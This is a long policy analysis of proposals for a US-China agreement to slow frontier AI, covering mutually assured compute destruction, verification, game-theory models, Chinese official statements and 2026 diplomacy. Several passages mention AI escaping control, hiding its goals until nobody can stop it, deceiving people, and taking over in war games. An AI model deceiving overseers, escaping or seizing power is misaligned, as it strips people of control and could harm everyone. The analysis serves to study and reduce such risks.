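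On the other hand, people's fear tends to fade over time. A deal signed in 2029 would have to outlast the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and a new president might care more about growth than about a danger that hadn't materialised. Success in alignment research could also weaken the deal by giving companies an argument for going faster. Countries might also fall out over something unrelated, as they did over Ukraine. Kokotajlo gives the example of a war over Taiwan.

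### Destroying the new data centres

Plan A's safeguard against a breakdown is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let the United States and China destroy each other's post-deal data centres. Kokotajlo recommends two methods and would use both.

One method is to build chips that need a rival's permission to keep running. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The other method is deliberately crude, because someone might hack such a system. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could send troops to take over its rival's sites. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before the troops arrived, so neither country would have them.

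Each country would put its most valuable hardware near its rival, so that the rival could destroy it if the deal broke down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that if the sites were further away, the owner would be more likely to defend them successfully, the two countries might fight a war over them, or the rival might decide that destroying them wasn't worth the trouble. Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, so that both could return to something like the balance that existed before the deal.

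The threat should deter governments from starting an intelligence explosion or hiding what their data centres are doing. If it doesn't, carrying it out should at least remove the compute overhang and slow the race that follows. In its suggestions for further work, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold change in compute changes the speed of an intelligence explosion by a factor of about six rather than five, with an 80% range of 3.5 to eight. At six times, if compute had grown a hundredfold under the deal, destroying all of that growth would make an intelligence explosion about 36 times slower, so one that would have taken ten days would take roughly a year.

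That would not return everyone to their 2029 position, though, because nobody can destroy published research. If training methods had become ten times as efficient since then, each stored chip could do as much as ten could in 2029.

The host countries would also have to agree. Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi quotes, can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if China chose Canada because it would be an easy target for the United States. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada as a host and thinks other countries would volunteer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and could ask to own part of the data centres or to see what they were doing. Hosts would also gain the power to destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo wouldn't want North Korea to have that power, and finds it very plausible that negotiations over who gets it would fail.

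Buterin sees it as an advantage that a few governments could each cause a "compute winter" for everyone, but none could shut down only the people it disliked and keep its own AI running. This holds as long as the other side retaliates.

### Would a government go through with it?

Under Plan A, China is supposed to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks the deal. Davidson doubts that it would. Under nuclear deterrence, Russia doesn't attack the United States because it expects retaliation. If the same logic applied to data centres, China would leave the American ones alone for fear of losing its own.

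If a country broke the deal, its rival would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because the country could otherwise rebuild quickly. Davidson thinks the targets would eventually include most of the physical economy of both countries. He points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and the pressure against wrecking the whole economy would be far greater.

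Mutual destruction might not even improve China's position. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. The cold storage would follow the pre-deal proportions of 80% for the United States and 8% for China. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth. This makes China's threat less believable than the American one, and gives China more reason to fear that the United States will use the system as an excuse.

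Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be huge, and says this is good because he doesn't want countries deleting each other's data centres over a tariff. He thinks a government should do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's superintelligence taking over the world, and should handle lesser disputes with ordinary pressure such as trade restrictions. On this view, the more an AI project frightens other governments, the less likely it is to go ahead.

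Kokotajlo also accepts that the threat could fail. Suppose a new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine, so they don't destroy anything. He thinks even this would be better than the race he expects without a deal, because the world would have had several years to study the problem and criticise the companies' arguments.

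This reply works if governments judge the danger about right. It works less well if the danger is serious but uncertain, because the losses from acting would be certain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Chinese leaders count an American superintelligence going wrong as a loss of 100, and the destruction of both countries' new data centres as a loss of 10 in 2031 and 60 in 2038. If destroying the data centres would remove the danger completely, it would be worthwhile in 2031 if they thought disaster was more than 10% likely, but in 2038 only if they thought it was more than 60% likely. The loss from destruction rises in this example because Plan A forecasts that the economy will depend more on AI every year. The threat would therefore be least believable in the later years, when there would be the most compute to destroy.

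Leaders would also have to decide quickly. Davidson worries that an intelligence explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its models elsewhere, while they were still deliberating. A critic responding to the AI Futures Project points out that, while radar can detect incoming missiles, the warning in this case would be a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing, concluding that an AI project had become too dangerous.

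Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres if they detected a violation. This would make the threat much more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of the world economy before anyone checked it.

The permission codes might allow a less drastic response. If chips start working again when the codes resume, China could withhold the codes for a week while the two governments argued. The United States would presumably do the same to China, but leaders might accept losing a week's output. The smaller loss would also make them more tempted to withhold codes in a trade dispute, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

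More countries at the frontier would complicate this. Davidson considers what would happen if Europe caught up. If some of its data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country alone could stop a European intelligence explosion. China and Europe could also agree to start one together.

### Deterrence without a deal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might use cyberattacks or, in the worst case, strike the data centres. To keep sabotage from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended agreeing on a ladder of responses, building data centres away from cities and making them more transparent.

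MAIM partly avoids Davidson's problem. A country that secretly sabotaged one training run wouldn't necessarily lose its own data centres, so it might be more willing to act. But it would have no inspectors to help it find out what its rival was doing, and the targets would be on the rival's soil. The threat of sabotage also doesn't set an agreed pace of development. Each side would keep going until it thought the other was about to attack, and could easily guess wrong.

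MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, combines a treaty with some of the same threats. Members would first respond to a violation with measures such as sanctions. If those failed, they could sabotage or seize the violator's hardware and, as a last resort, use military force to stop the development of superintelligence. The same measures would apply to countries outside the agreement, because one reckless project anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint.

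Members could enforce these rules without destroying their own economies, and a halt would leave fewer new data centres to destroy. They could also respond to a minor violation with sanctions. But the last resort, bombing a data centre, might not be a believable threat against a nuclear power, since few leaders would bomb one in China or the United States based on disputed evidence.

### The risk of war

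Kokotajlo acknowledges that mutually assured compute destruction could still lead to a third world war, though he wants it to be an "off-ramp" from one. If the new American data centres were in Northern Virginia, China could destroy them only by firing missiles at the outskirts of Washington. Destroying chips in Mongolia would be a terrible economic loss, but would probably kill few people.

This depends on the owner giving up the sites. Davidson describes how a country planning to break the deal might secretly disable the shutdown codes, prepare to fly in troops to protect its data centres, and plan to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival noticed. A government that feared such a plan would have a reason to strike first, even if the plan didn't exist.

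A race carries its own risk of war. A slowdown should reduce that risk while it lasts, because each side could see what the other was building. Most of the danger would come in the days after a breakdown, when both governments would have to decide what to do about the new data centres without knowing what the other would do.

Davidson suggests making a fight less likely by keeping American forces away from the country that hosts the American data centres, and holding every other country to the same rule. The United States would then have to leave some of its most valuable property undefended on China's border, which a president might find harder to accept than Chinese inspectors.

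## What the United States and China would each need to accept the deal

The United States and China would each sign only if it feared the race more than it disliked the deal's risks and limits, and doubted that it would win. Each would also need to be able to prove its compliance. A government can change its mind about the danger in a week, but proving compliance takes preparation, so both could want a deal and still be unable to make one.

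### Washington's reasons

80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo how he would persuade an American security official who cares mainly about national interests. He gave three arguments and hopes that someone who rejects two of them will still accept the remaining one.

One is loss of control, which he considers more likely than not under current conditions. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident in the country that owns them. An AI that turned against humans would endanger its owner as much as anyone else.

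Another danger is dictatorship at home. An official who wants the United States to beat China because the United States is a democracy should also want it to stay one. Kokotajlo imagines a president and the head of an AI company fighting for control of the superintelligences, with the winner able to rule the country. Superintelligence would be useful in nearly any kind of power struggle, including domestic ones, where nuclear weapons are of little use. He argues that even people who would like to be dictator should hesitate, because somebody else might win.

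The last worry is war. Other governments would be terrified of an American superintelligence, so even a president with no other worries should fear a nuclear strike or an assassination.

The argument about dictatorship is weakest with presidents and heads of AI companies, who Kokotajlo concedes might be somewhat tempted to race, and a deal would need the president's agreement. Congress could also do a lot to prevent a dictatorship without involving China. The arguments about war and loss of control give the United States a better reason to want limits on both countries.

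An official could accept all three and still prefer to stay ahead. Anyone who thinks a year or two is enough would find the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure more attractive than a tie. When 80,000 Hours asked which country was less likely to want a deal, Kokotajlo said it was probably the United States. He expects Americans to take loss of control more seriously than the Chinese do, but he also expects the leading country to conclude that things are going fine.

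### Beijing's reasons

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. As long as they hold these views, he doesn't expect them to want a deal.

He sees two ways this could change. More incidents like the Hugging Face hack might frighten Chinese leaders. Or they might decide that the American advantage in compute will keep them behind, and that superintelligence is too close for them to plan decades ahead. Even a six-month American lead could then look intolerable. Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie.

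According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. But a critic responding to the AI Futures Project points out that China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, while the American lead in AI models is only about eight months. The critic isn't sure that the American lead will last, that it will be decisive, or that Chinese leaders will recognise this in time. All three would have to be true for fear of falling behind to persuade China to negotiate.

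### What Chinese officials and scholars say

At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He offered to help draw up rules through the United Nations. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and other statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. They suggest that Beijing wants a part in writing the rules. But MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and neither Ding nor Li proposed slowing down in these remarks.

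More recent statements are less encouraging. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), he began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of online information and more home-grown technology, but not slower development. Lee thinks Americans mostly argue about safety versus speed, while Chinese officials argue about control versus speed. Lee also asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he says that AI must stay under "human control".

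Chinese officials who trust the state's control over society may also expect it to work on a rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might simply shut the AI down, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. That could work if officials noticed the problem early, but it wouldn't help much against the AI Kokotajlo worries about most, one that hides its goals until nobody can stop it.

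China's foreign ministry has dismissed a call for a slowdown by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as fearmongering. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), his essay also warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, concluded that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Because Beijing was rejecting a slowdown that came with continued chip restrictions, its reaction is weaker evidence about how it would respond to Plan A, which would give China access to American research.

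Chinese scholars are more open to cooperation. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Xiao Qian recommends more expert dialogue, better communication about AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Sun Chenghao lists loss of control among the risks both countries share, but thinks that distrust and the difficulty of verification will limit cooperation on nuclear weapons and other strategic systems. Neither proposes a ceiling on capabilities. Lee also thinks that the Chinese researchers and officials who work on such risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

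Another contributor, Lu Chuanying, explains that China's strategy documents don't explicitly mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks. China instead concentrates on spreading AI through factories and public services. CNAS (2026) likewise finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. A capability ceiling might therefore be a smaller sacrifice for China than for the United States, since Plan A would let factories keep adopting AI. But a government that isn't aiming for superintelligence may also see little reason to let in American inspectors to prevent it.

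Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

On the whole, these statements suggest that Chinese leaders worry about AI but don't yet think racing is more dangerous than accepting limits. The statements are also partly bargaining positions, since a government that hopes for a good offer has reason not to look eager.

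### The race as a game

Qi Haotian, writing about military AI in the Tsinghua collection, fears that the United States and China could "win the race but lose security", and he expects neither to make the first concession. A simple game-theory model helps explain why, and what might change that.

Suppose each country can either race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A country that races alone always wins. If both hold back, each gets 60, the average of winning and losing, so the only benefit of restraint is safety. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

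If either country races, there is a probability *d* of catastrophe. One country's average results are then:

| Danger (*d*) | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 18 | 54 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

At 10% danger, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gets it 90 instead of 60 if the other slows down, and 54 instead of 18 if the other races too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 54, although both would prefer the 60 they would get by slowing down together.

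At 50% danger, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 60 instead of 50. With these numbers, mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger exceeds 40%.

But fear alone doesn't end the race, because a country that expects its rival to race still gets 30 by racing and only 10 by holding back. Two frightened governments could therefore keep racing, each waiting for the other to stop. They would have to stop together, and each would need a reason to believe the other had stopped.

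Verification helps with this, and it also makes restraint stable at lower levels of danger. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to rejoin the race on equal terms. Holding back is then better than cheating if

60 > (1 − *d*) × (100 − 40*q*)

With no inspections, leaders would need to see a danger above 40% to keep the deal. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, 25% is enough, and if they catch 90%, about 6% is enough. Good inspections could let leaders who are only moderately worried keep a deal. But catching a cheat late is worth much less, because the country that kept the deal would have to start the race from behind.

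The value of winning also matters. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. CNAS doubts this because a country would still have to turn its AI into wealth and power, which might not always work. If winning were worth only 70 and losing 50, restraint would be stable whenever the danger was above 14%, even without inspections. People who expect the most from superintelligence therefore tend to have the strongest reasons both to fear a race and to want to win it.

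Qi warns that both countries could lose security. This implies that their competition over military AI is not zero-sum, although he calls it that, because in a zero-sum game one country's loss is always the other's gain.

### What each side would give up

In the game, the two countries are equally strong and split the benefits of restraint equally, but in reality they would have to bargain over the split.

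Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because companies would publish their research. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China. In return, the deal would lock in an American advantage in compute. Kokotajlo has no strong opinion about the exact terms and would let negotiators add or remove concessions until both sides were satisfied.

Each side may gain less from this exchange than it appears to. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply penetrated the American AI companies. If so, Washington would be giving up secrets it is already losing, but Beijing would also gain less from the deal. The United States would keep a lead in compute, but a much smaller one. Its share was five times China's in May 2025, according to CFR, but is only 1.75 times China's by 2040 in Plan A's scenario.

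Friedman thinks the approach confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side would find worthwhile to accept and keep. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI, but they still disagree about who should be ahead afterwards. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but these are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment, even with verification.

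To test this, we can extend the game so that the two countries have 120 points to divide if both hold back, and can divide them however they like by trading chips or access to research. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a race. Without any danger, racing would be worth 92 points to it (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20). If Beijing puts its own chance at 60%, racing would be worth 68 points to it. Together they would want 160 points, but there are only 120. Even if inspectors catch every cheat, no terms can satisfy both countries unless they think the danger is at least 25%.

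So Friedman is right that verification isn't enough, but the problem in this example is that both countries expect to win. If Beijing agreed that its chance was only 10%, racing would be worth 28 to it. The two countries' demands would add up to exactly 120, and any danger would leave room for a deal. His objection is strongest when each government is confident of winning, and much weaker when they agree about who is ahead.

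Both governments also have to see the danger. If Beijing still expected a 60% chance of winning and put the danger at only 5%, Washington would have to put it at about 40% before any terms would be acceptable to both. A very frightened United States could in principle get a calm China to agree, but only by giving it more than half of the benefits, which would be hard to defend in Washington.

Friedman argues that understanding the danger might not be enough to win over Chinese leaders either, because the Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security and AI as a way to strengthen the state. That seems right, so a deal might have to give up some transparency to get China's agreement. Kokotajlo is willing to adjust the terms, which leaves room for this, though less transparency would also make the deal less safe.

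Both countries might also object to a term that gives each the power to destroy the other's data centres. The critic responding to the AI Futures Project suggests that China might worry about an unstable American president using this power over something unrelated to AI. The United States might worry that China would gain an advantage if both countries lost their AI chips, because China's economy could depend on them less.

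### Chips that nobody can account for

Even if both governments liked the terms, China might be unable to prove it was complying. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring some in anyway. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where all of these chips are.

Suppose China agrees to declare every chip, but American inspectors check sales records and find that many are missing. Chinese officials say, truthfully, that they can't find them either. The Americans can't tell this apart from a secret project, because a dishonest government would give the same answer. The deal could then fail even though both sides wanted it.

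The share of chips that China can't account for could easily be too large to overlook. The AI Futures Project expects about 1.5% of China's chips to escape inspection. If China had lost track of 10%, that would be more than six times as many.

Kokotajlo therefore thinks it matters more whether Beijing can locate China's chips than whether Washington can. If each government knows where its own chips are, the two can show each other the locations once they want a deal. China could start now by making owners register smuggled chips. It might be reluctant, because American spies could use the register to find the smugglers.

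Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. Some people blame the resentment the controls cause in China. He grants that this may be true, but he worries more about smuggling, since the two countries would be rivals anyway. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them, though he doesn't hold this view strongly.

Repealing the export controls would let China buy chips openly, which would make the chips easier to trace, but it would also reduce the American compute lead and perhaps convince Beijing that it could win. Enforcing them would preserve the lead and give Beijing more reason to want a tie, but cause more resentment. Anthropic also wants stricter enforcement, in order to stay ahead, so people who want to win the race and people who want to end it could both support it. Friedman would keep the controls and offer to relax them in exchange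 for Chinese commitments. That would work best if the controls were enforced, because China has less reason to make commitments in exchange for chips that it can already smuggle.

Even if both governments knew where the chips were, each would still have to do work that doesn't come easily to it. Friedman points out that China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military-linked work. The United States has stronger courts and more outside experts, but its government can't quickly reorganise privately owned laboratories and data centres. In his view, Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. China would have to become much more open before others believed its declarations, and the US government would need much more power over American companies to keep its side of the deal.

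## Routes from the politics of 2026 to an agreement

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed anything like Plan A or MIRI's treaty, and people who want an agreement disagree about how governments might reach one. Some expect a crisis to frighten leaders into adopting a plan already written. Others want the United States to regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. A more gradual approach starts with small measures, such as tracking chips and developing inspection equipment, that would make a later treaty easier. Governments could pursue all three routes, but some would take much longer than others.

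### A crisis, with a plan ready

The economist Milton Friedman said that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the future then belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project published Plan A with this in mind. In Plan A's scenario, several "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's model Mythos, convince Washington that AI is getting out of control. Thezvi thinks the government's actual response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

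Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a similar example. The Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering export controls on a Claude model and stopping its deployment, because it feared jailbreaks. Whatever the merits of the order, he finds it encouraging that a government can reverse itself quickly. He also points out that until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, an American alliance with it was out of the question.

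These examples show that governments can act fast in a crisis, but they might not choose a deal with China. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement expects presidential candidates to compete to offer the simplest answer, a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader thinks the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations provide the legal authority, and notes that the United States once banned alcohol. A takeover wouldn't rule out a deal, but a president who had just gained control of the world's leading AI projects might be less keen to slow them down.

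Kokotajlo says Plan A does not strictly require new technology. Inspectors could visit every large data centre today and confirm by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. But then nobody could use the AI that runs on them, which is stricter than even Plan S. To keep serving customers during the emergency, operators would need equipment that stops a data centre from training models, and somebody would have to develop it before the crisis. If governments prepare nothing, the only stop they can verify right away is a full shutdown, which is also the most expensive kind.

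### How late the shutdowns come in war games

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, which Kokotajlo calls war games, give some idea of how a crisis might go. Of the roughly 100 games, about ten began with a deal in prospect, and most of the rest follow a standard design. They start a few months before companies automate AI research, in the world of *AI 2027* or a version of it that takes place up to three years later. Players take roles such as a president, the head of an AI company or the AIs themselves, and try to act as that person or system realistically would. A game has six or seven turns and covers about a year.

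In these games, the United States usually races China, the American companies race each other, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries notice late that they are about to lose their power. The public gets very angry but rarely achieves much. By the end, people have put superintelligent AIs in charge of so much that the AIs could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, the AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause, but the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster.

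Kokotajlo says that American and Chinese leaders agree to a drastic shutdown in "a whole bunch" of the games, though not in most. They tend to do it after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue, which is usually too late. In the three or four games that ended with a coalition hunting an escaped AI, the United States, China or both were cheating even then, by running a covert project on smuggled chips.

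This is weak evidence about real governments, partly because the game's design makes late shutdowns likely. With six or seven turns in a year, each lasts about two months. If automation is four months away at the start, players get two turns before it happens, and a president who spends one waiting for more information has used half the time. Real leaders have had years of warning, although they may not use that time any better.

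The results also depend on choices that the games can't test. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned, so the number of takeovers is weak evidence of how hard alignment is. The project ran some of the games while it was writing *AI 2027*, so it's no surprise that they resemble it. A player who shuts down the AI industry doesn't have to face voters or shareholders afterwards. Most of the hundred games share the same assumptions, so they provide less evidence than a hundred independent games would.

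The Day After AGI exercises from RAND, an American research organisation, are designed differently. Participants play senior officials at a meeting of a National Security Council committee. They face an acute AI crisis, discuss options their staffs present, and recommend a response to the president. This looks more like how the US government would decide. But everyone plays an American official, so the exercises can't show whether the Chinese government would accept what the participants recommend.

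War games are probably better at finding holes in a plan than at measuring how likely something is. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about the games the Japanese navy played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of them, the player commanding the Americans waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The Japanese dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost. The late shutdowns are useful in the same way, because they show that a plan that relies on a crisis needs a way to handle one that comes too late.

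### Ngo's criticism

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to critique its drafts, thinks Plan A focuses too much on rivalry with China and too little on domestic politics. He expects AI to cause serious trouble inside both the United States and China well before anyone builds superintelligence, and he expects this to make their leaders cautious. Republicans worry that AI companies will censor them, as they believe social media companies did, while Democrats worry about the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. The Chinese Communist Party wants to keep control of its population, and although AI helps with surveillance, it could also help people express discontent.

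He adds that politicians usually care more about domestic issues than foreign ones. Even at the height of the Cold War, civil rights and Vietnam divided the United States, and it never raced against the Soviet Union as hard as a united country could have. That seems right about the economy as a whole, but the two countries still built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. AI companies can likewise keep racing while politicians argue about domestic issues.

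Ngo also fears that talk of a race helps cause one, because holding back looks naive if every proposal assumes that neither country can trust the other. Thezvi dislikes the race framing too, but thinks most people would dismiss a scenario that ignored it. Both could be right, since the framing could do harm and still be necessary for people to take a scenario seriously.

Recent events fit Ngo's account only partly. China's minister of state security put political security first in his September essay on AI risks, as Ngo would predict, but he didn't ask for slower development. American politicians might also respond to domestic pressure with rules that hardly affect frontier AI development. According to CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash*, the White House's policy framework of March 2026 focused on overriding state regulations and included some federal measures to protect children.

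There is a lot of pressure to regulate AI. CFR counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a poll that December, supporters of more regulation led by 48 percentage points. But voters can want more regulation without wanting a slowdown, and CFR considers a draconian pause just as politically unsustainable as having almost no federal rules.

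It's also hard to guess which issue will matter most. Kokotajlo recalls that almost everyone used to expect the public to worry about jobs and not take superintelligence seriously. Instead, many Americans now fear an AI takeover, and data centres' water use became a political issue that few had predicted.

### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he basically agrees with the domestic part of Ngo's criticism and that Plan A was "too DC-brained". The plan accepted the view that the United States can't regulate AI until China does too, although much of the American public already wants strict rules whatever China does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies, see what China does, and negotiate if China races ahead.

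He considers this more realistic and a better strategy. An American president who had already imposed costly limits on American companies would be more believable in Beijing than one who proposed a slowdown at a summit while racing at full speed. The limits would also start working immediately, which matters because a company might make a breakthrough while diplomats were still negotiating.

His main suggestion is to let AI companies use only 20% of their compute for research and training, with the other 80% serving customers. He thinks they now spend perhaps half on research and training. Regulators would only have to check roughly what each data centre was doing, so the government would need little expertise to enforce the rule. Prices would also fall, because more compute would be available to customers. He guesses that AI progress would slow by 25% to 50%, but stresses that he hasn't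 worked the idea out in detail.

It's possible to check this guess roughly. Going from 50% to 20% leaves a company with 40% of the research compute it would otherwise have. The effect on research speed then depends on how much compute matters:

| How research speed grows with compute | Speed under the rule | Time for a step that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 40% | 30 months |
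| Five times faster for each tenfold increase | 53% | 23 months |
| With the square root | 63% | 19 months |
| With the 0.3 power | 76% | 16 months |

The last three rows correspond to slowdowns of 47%, 37% and 24%, so Kokotajlo's guess looks reasonable. But under the rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would still happen, over perhaps a year and a half or two. Companies would also have a reason to disguise research as work for customers, for example by selling AI labour to a friendly firm that did research for them.

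The obvious objection is that China would catch up. If American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese companies kept their present pace, China would close a six-month gap in about a year, or in about two years if American companies slowed by only a quarter. Kokotajlo expects China to gain much less than this, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. He says that slowing American progress is the most effective way to slow Chinese progress. China's reliance on copying is a good reason to expect it to have trouble overtaking the United States, but a weaker reason to expect the gap to stay at six months, because China would close it by copying.

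Either way, Washington would probably have a year or two to persuade China to accept similar rules. Kokotajlo would begin immediately. He imagines American officials telling their Chinese counterparts that the new limits are already helping China, and that the United States would like to agree within four weeks on how China will do something similar. Four weeks seems very optimistic. The United States would also have less to offer once it had already slowed down, and China might accept the help without slowing down in return.

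The AI companies may resist less than expected. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after Plan A came out, 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition. Supporting such a power in principle is much easier than supporting its use next month. Still, their endorsement is a shift, because until recently the companies' stated plan was basically to race.

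### Small steps toward verification

Some measures would help even without a treaty. Kokotajlo would have governments pay for verification equipment, ask intelligence agencies to locate the chips, protect whistleblowers, and hire people who can evaluate AI models. Companies would have to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave and give government auditors more information about training. MIRI's draft also allows a gradual start.

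One advantage of starting early is that new data centres would soon hold more compute than old ones. Suppose governments required every new data centre to include monitoring equipment, and the world's compute tripled each year. New centres would then hold two-thirds of all compute after one year and 89% after two. By the time countries wanted a deal, they would have to refit or shut down only a small part of the total. Kokotajlo thinks that even announcing that such a rule might come would persuade some companies to start work on the equipment.

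The AI Futures Project learned how much this preparation matters while writing its scenario. Its members wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause at a certain date, but realised that much of the verification technology wouldn't exist by then. They had to add a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

That work is behind schedule. Dave Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also argues that verification can never remove the need for trust, because each country would still have to trust the inspectors, the other country's initial declaration of its chips and the rules for judging evidence. This is a good argument for starting small. If American and Chinese engineers jointly monitored one unimportant data centre for a year, they would find out, while little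 was at stake, which of these cause arguments.

Small steps can become a substitute for larger ones. A company that has hired an auditor can tell Congress that further rules are unnecessary. Small steps also take time, and if Kokotajlo's forecast is right, there may be only about two years left.

### The measures of 2026

The United States and China took one small step in September 2026. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before a summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

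The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound more ambitious than they are. As *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The Chinese announcement uses the term "AI" instead.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. A week later, with the November round still due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would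 staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

The channel could be useful in a case like the Hugging Face hack. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, the United States could tell China that it was an accident. But China would have to trust that claim, and neither country has promised to limit anything. The nuclear hotline gives some idea of what agreements might follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in June 1963. Within two months they had agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test, but they didn't agree on limits for their long-range missiles until 1972.

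On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president said at the launch that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

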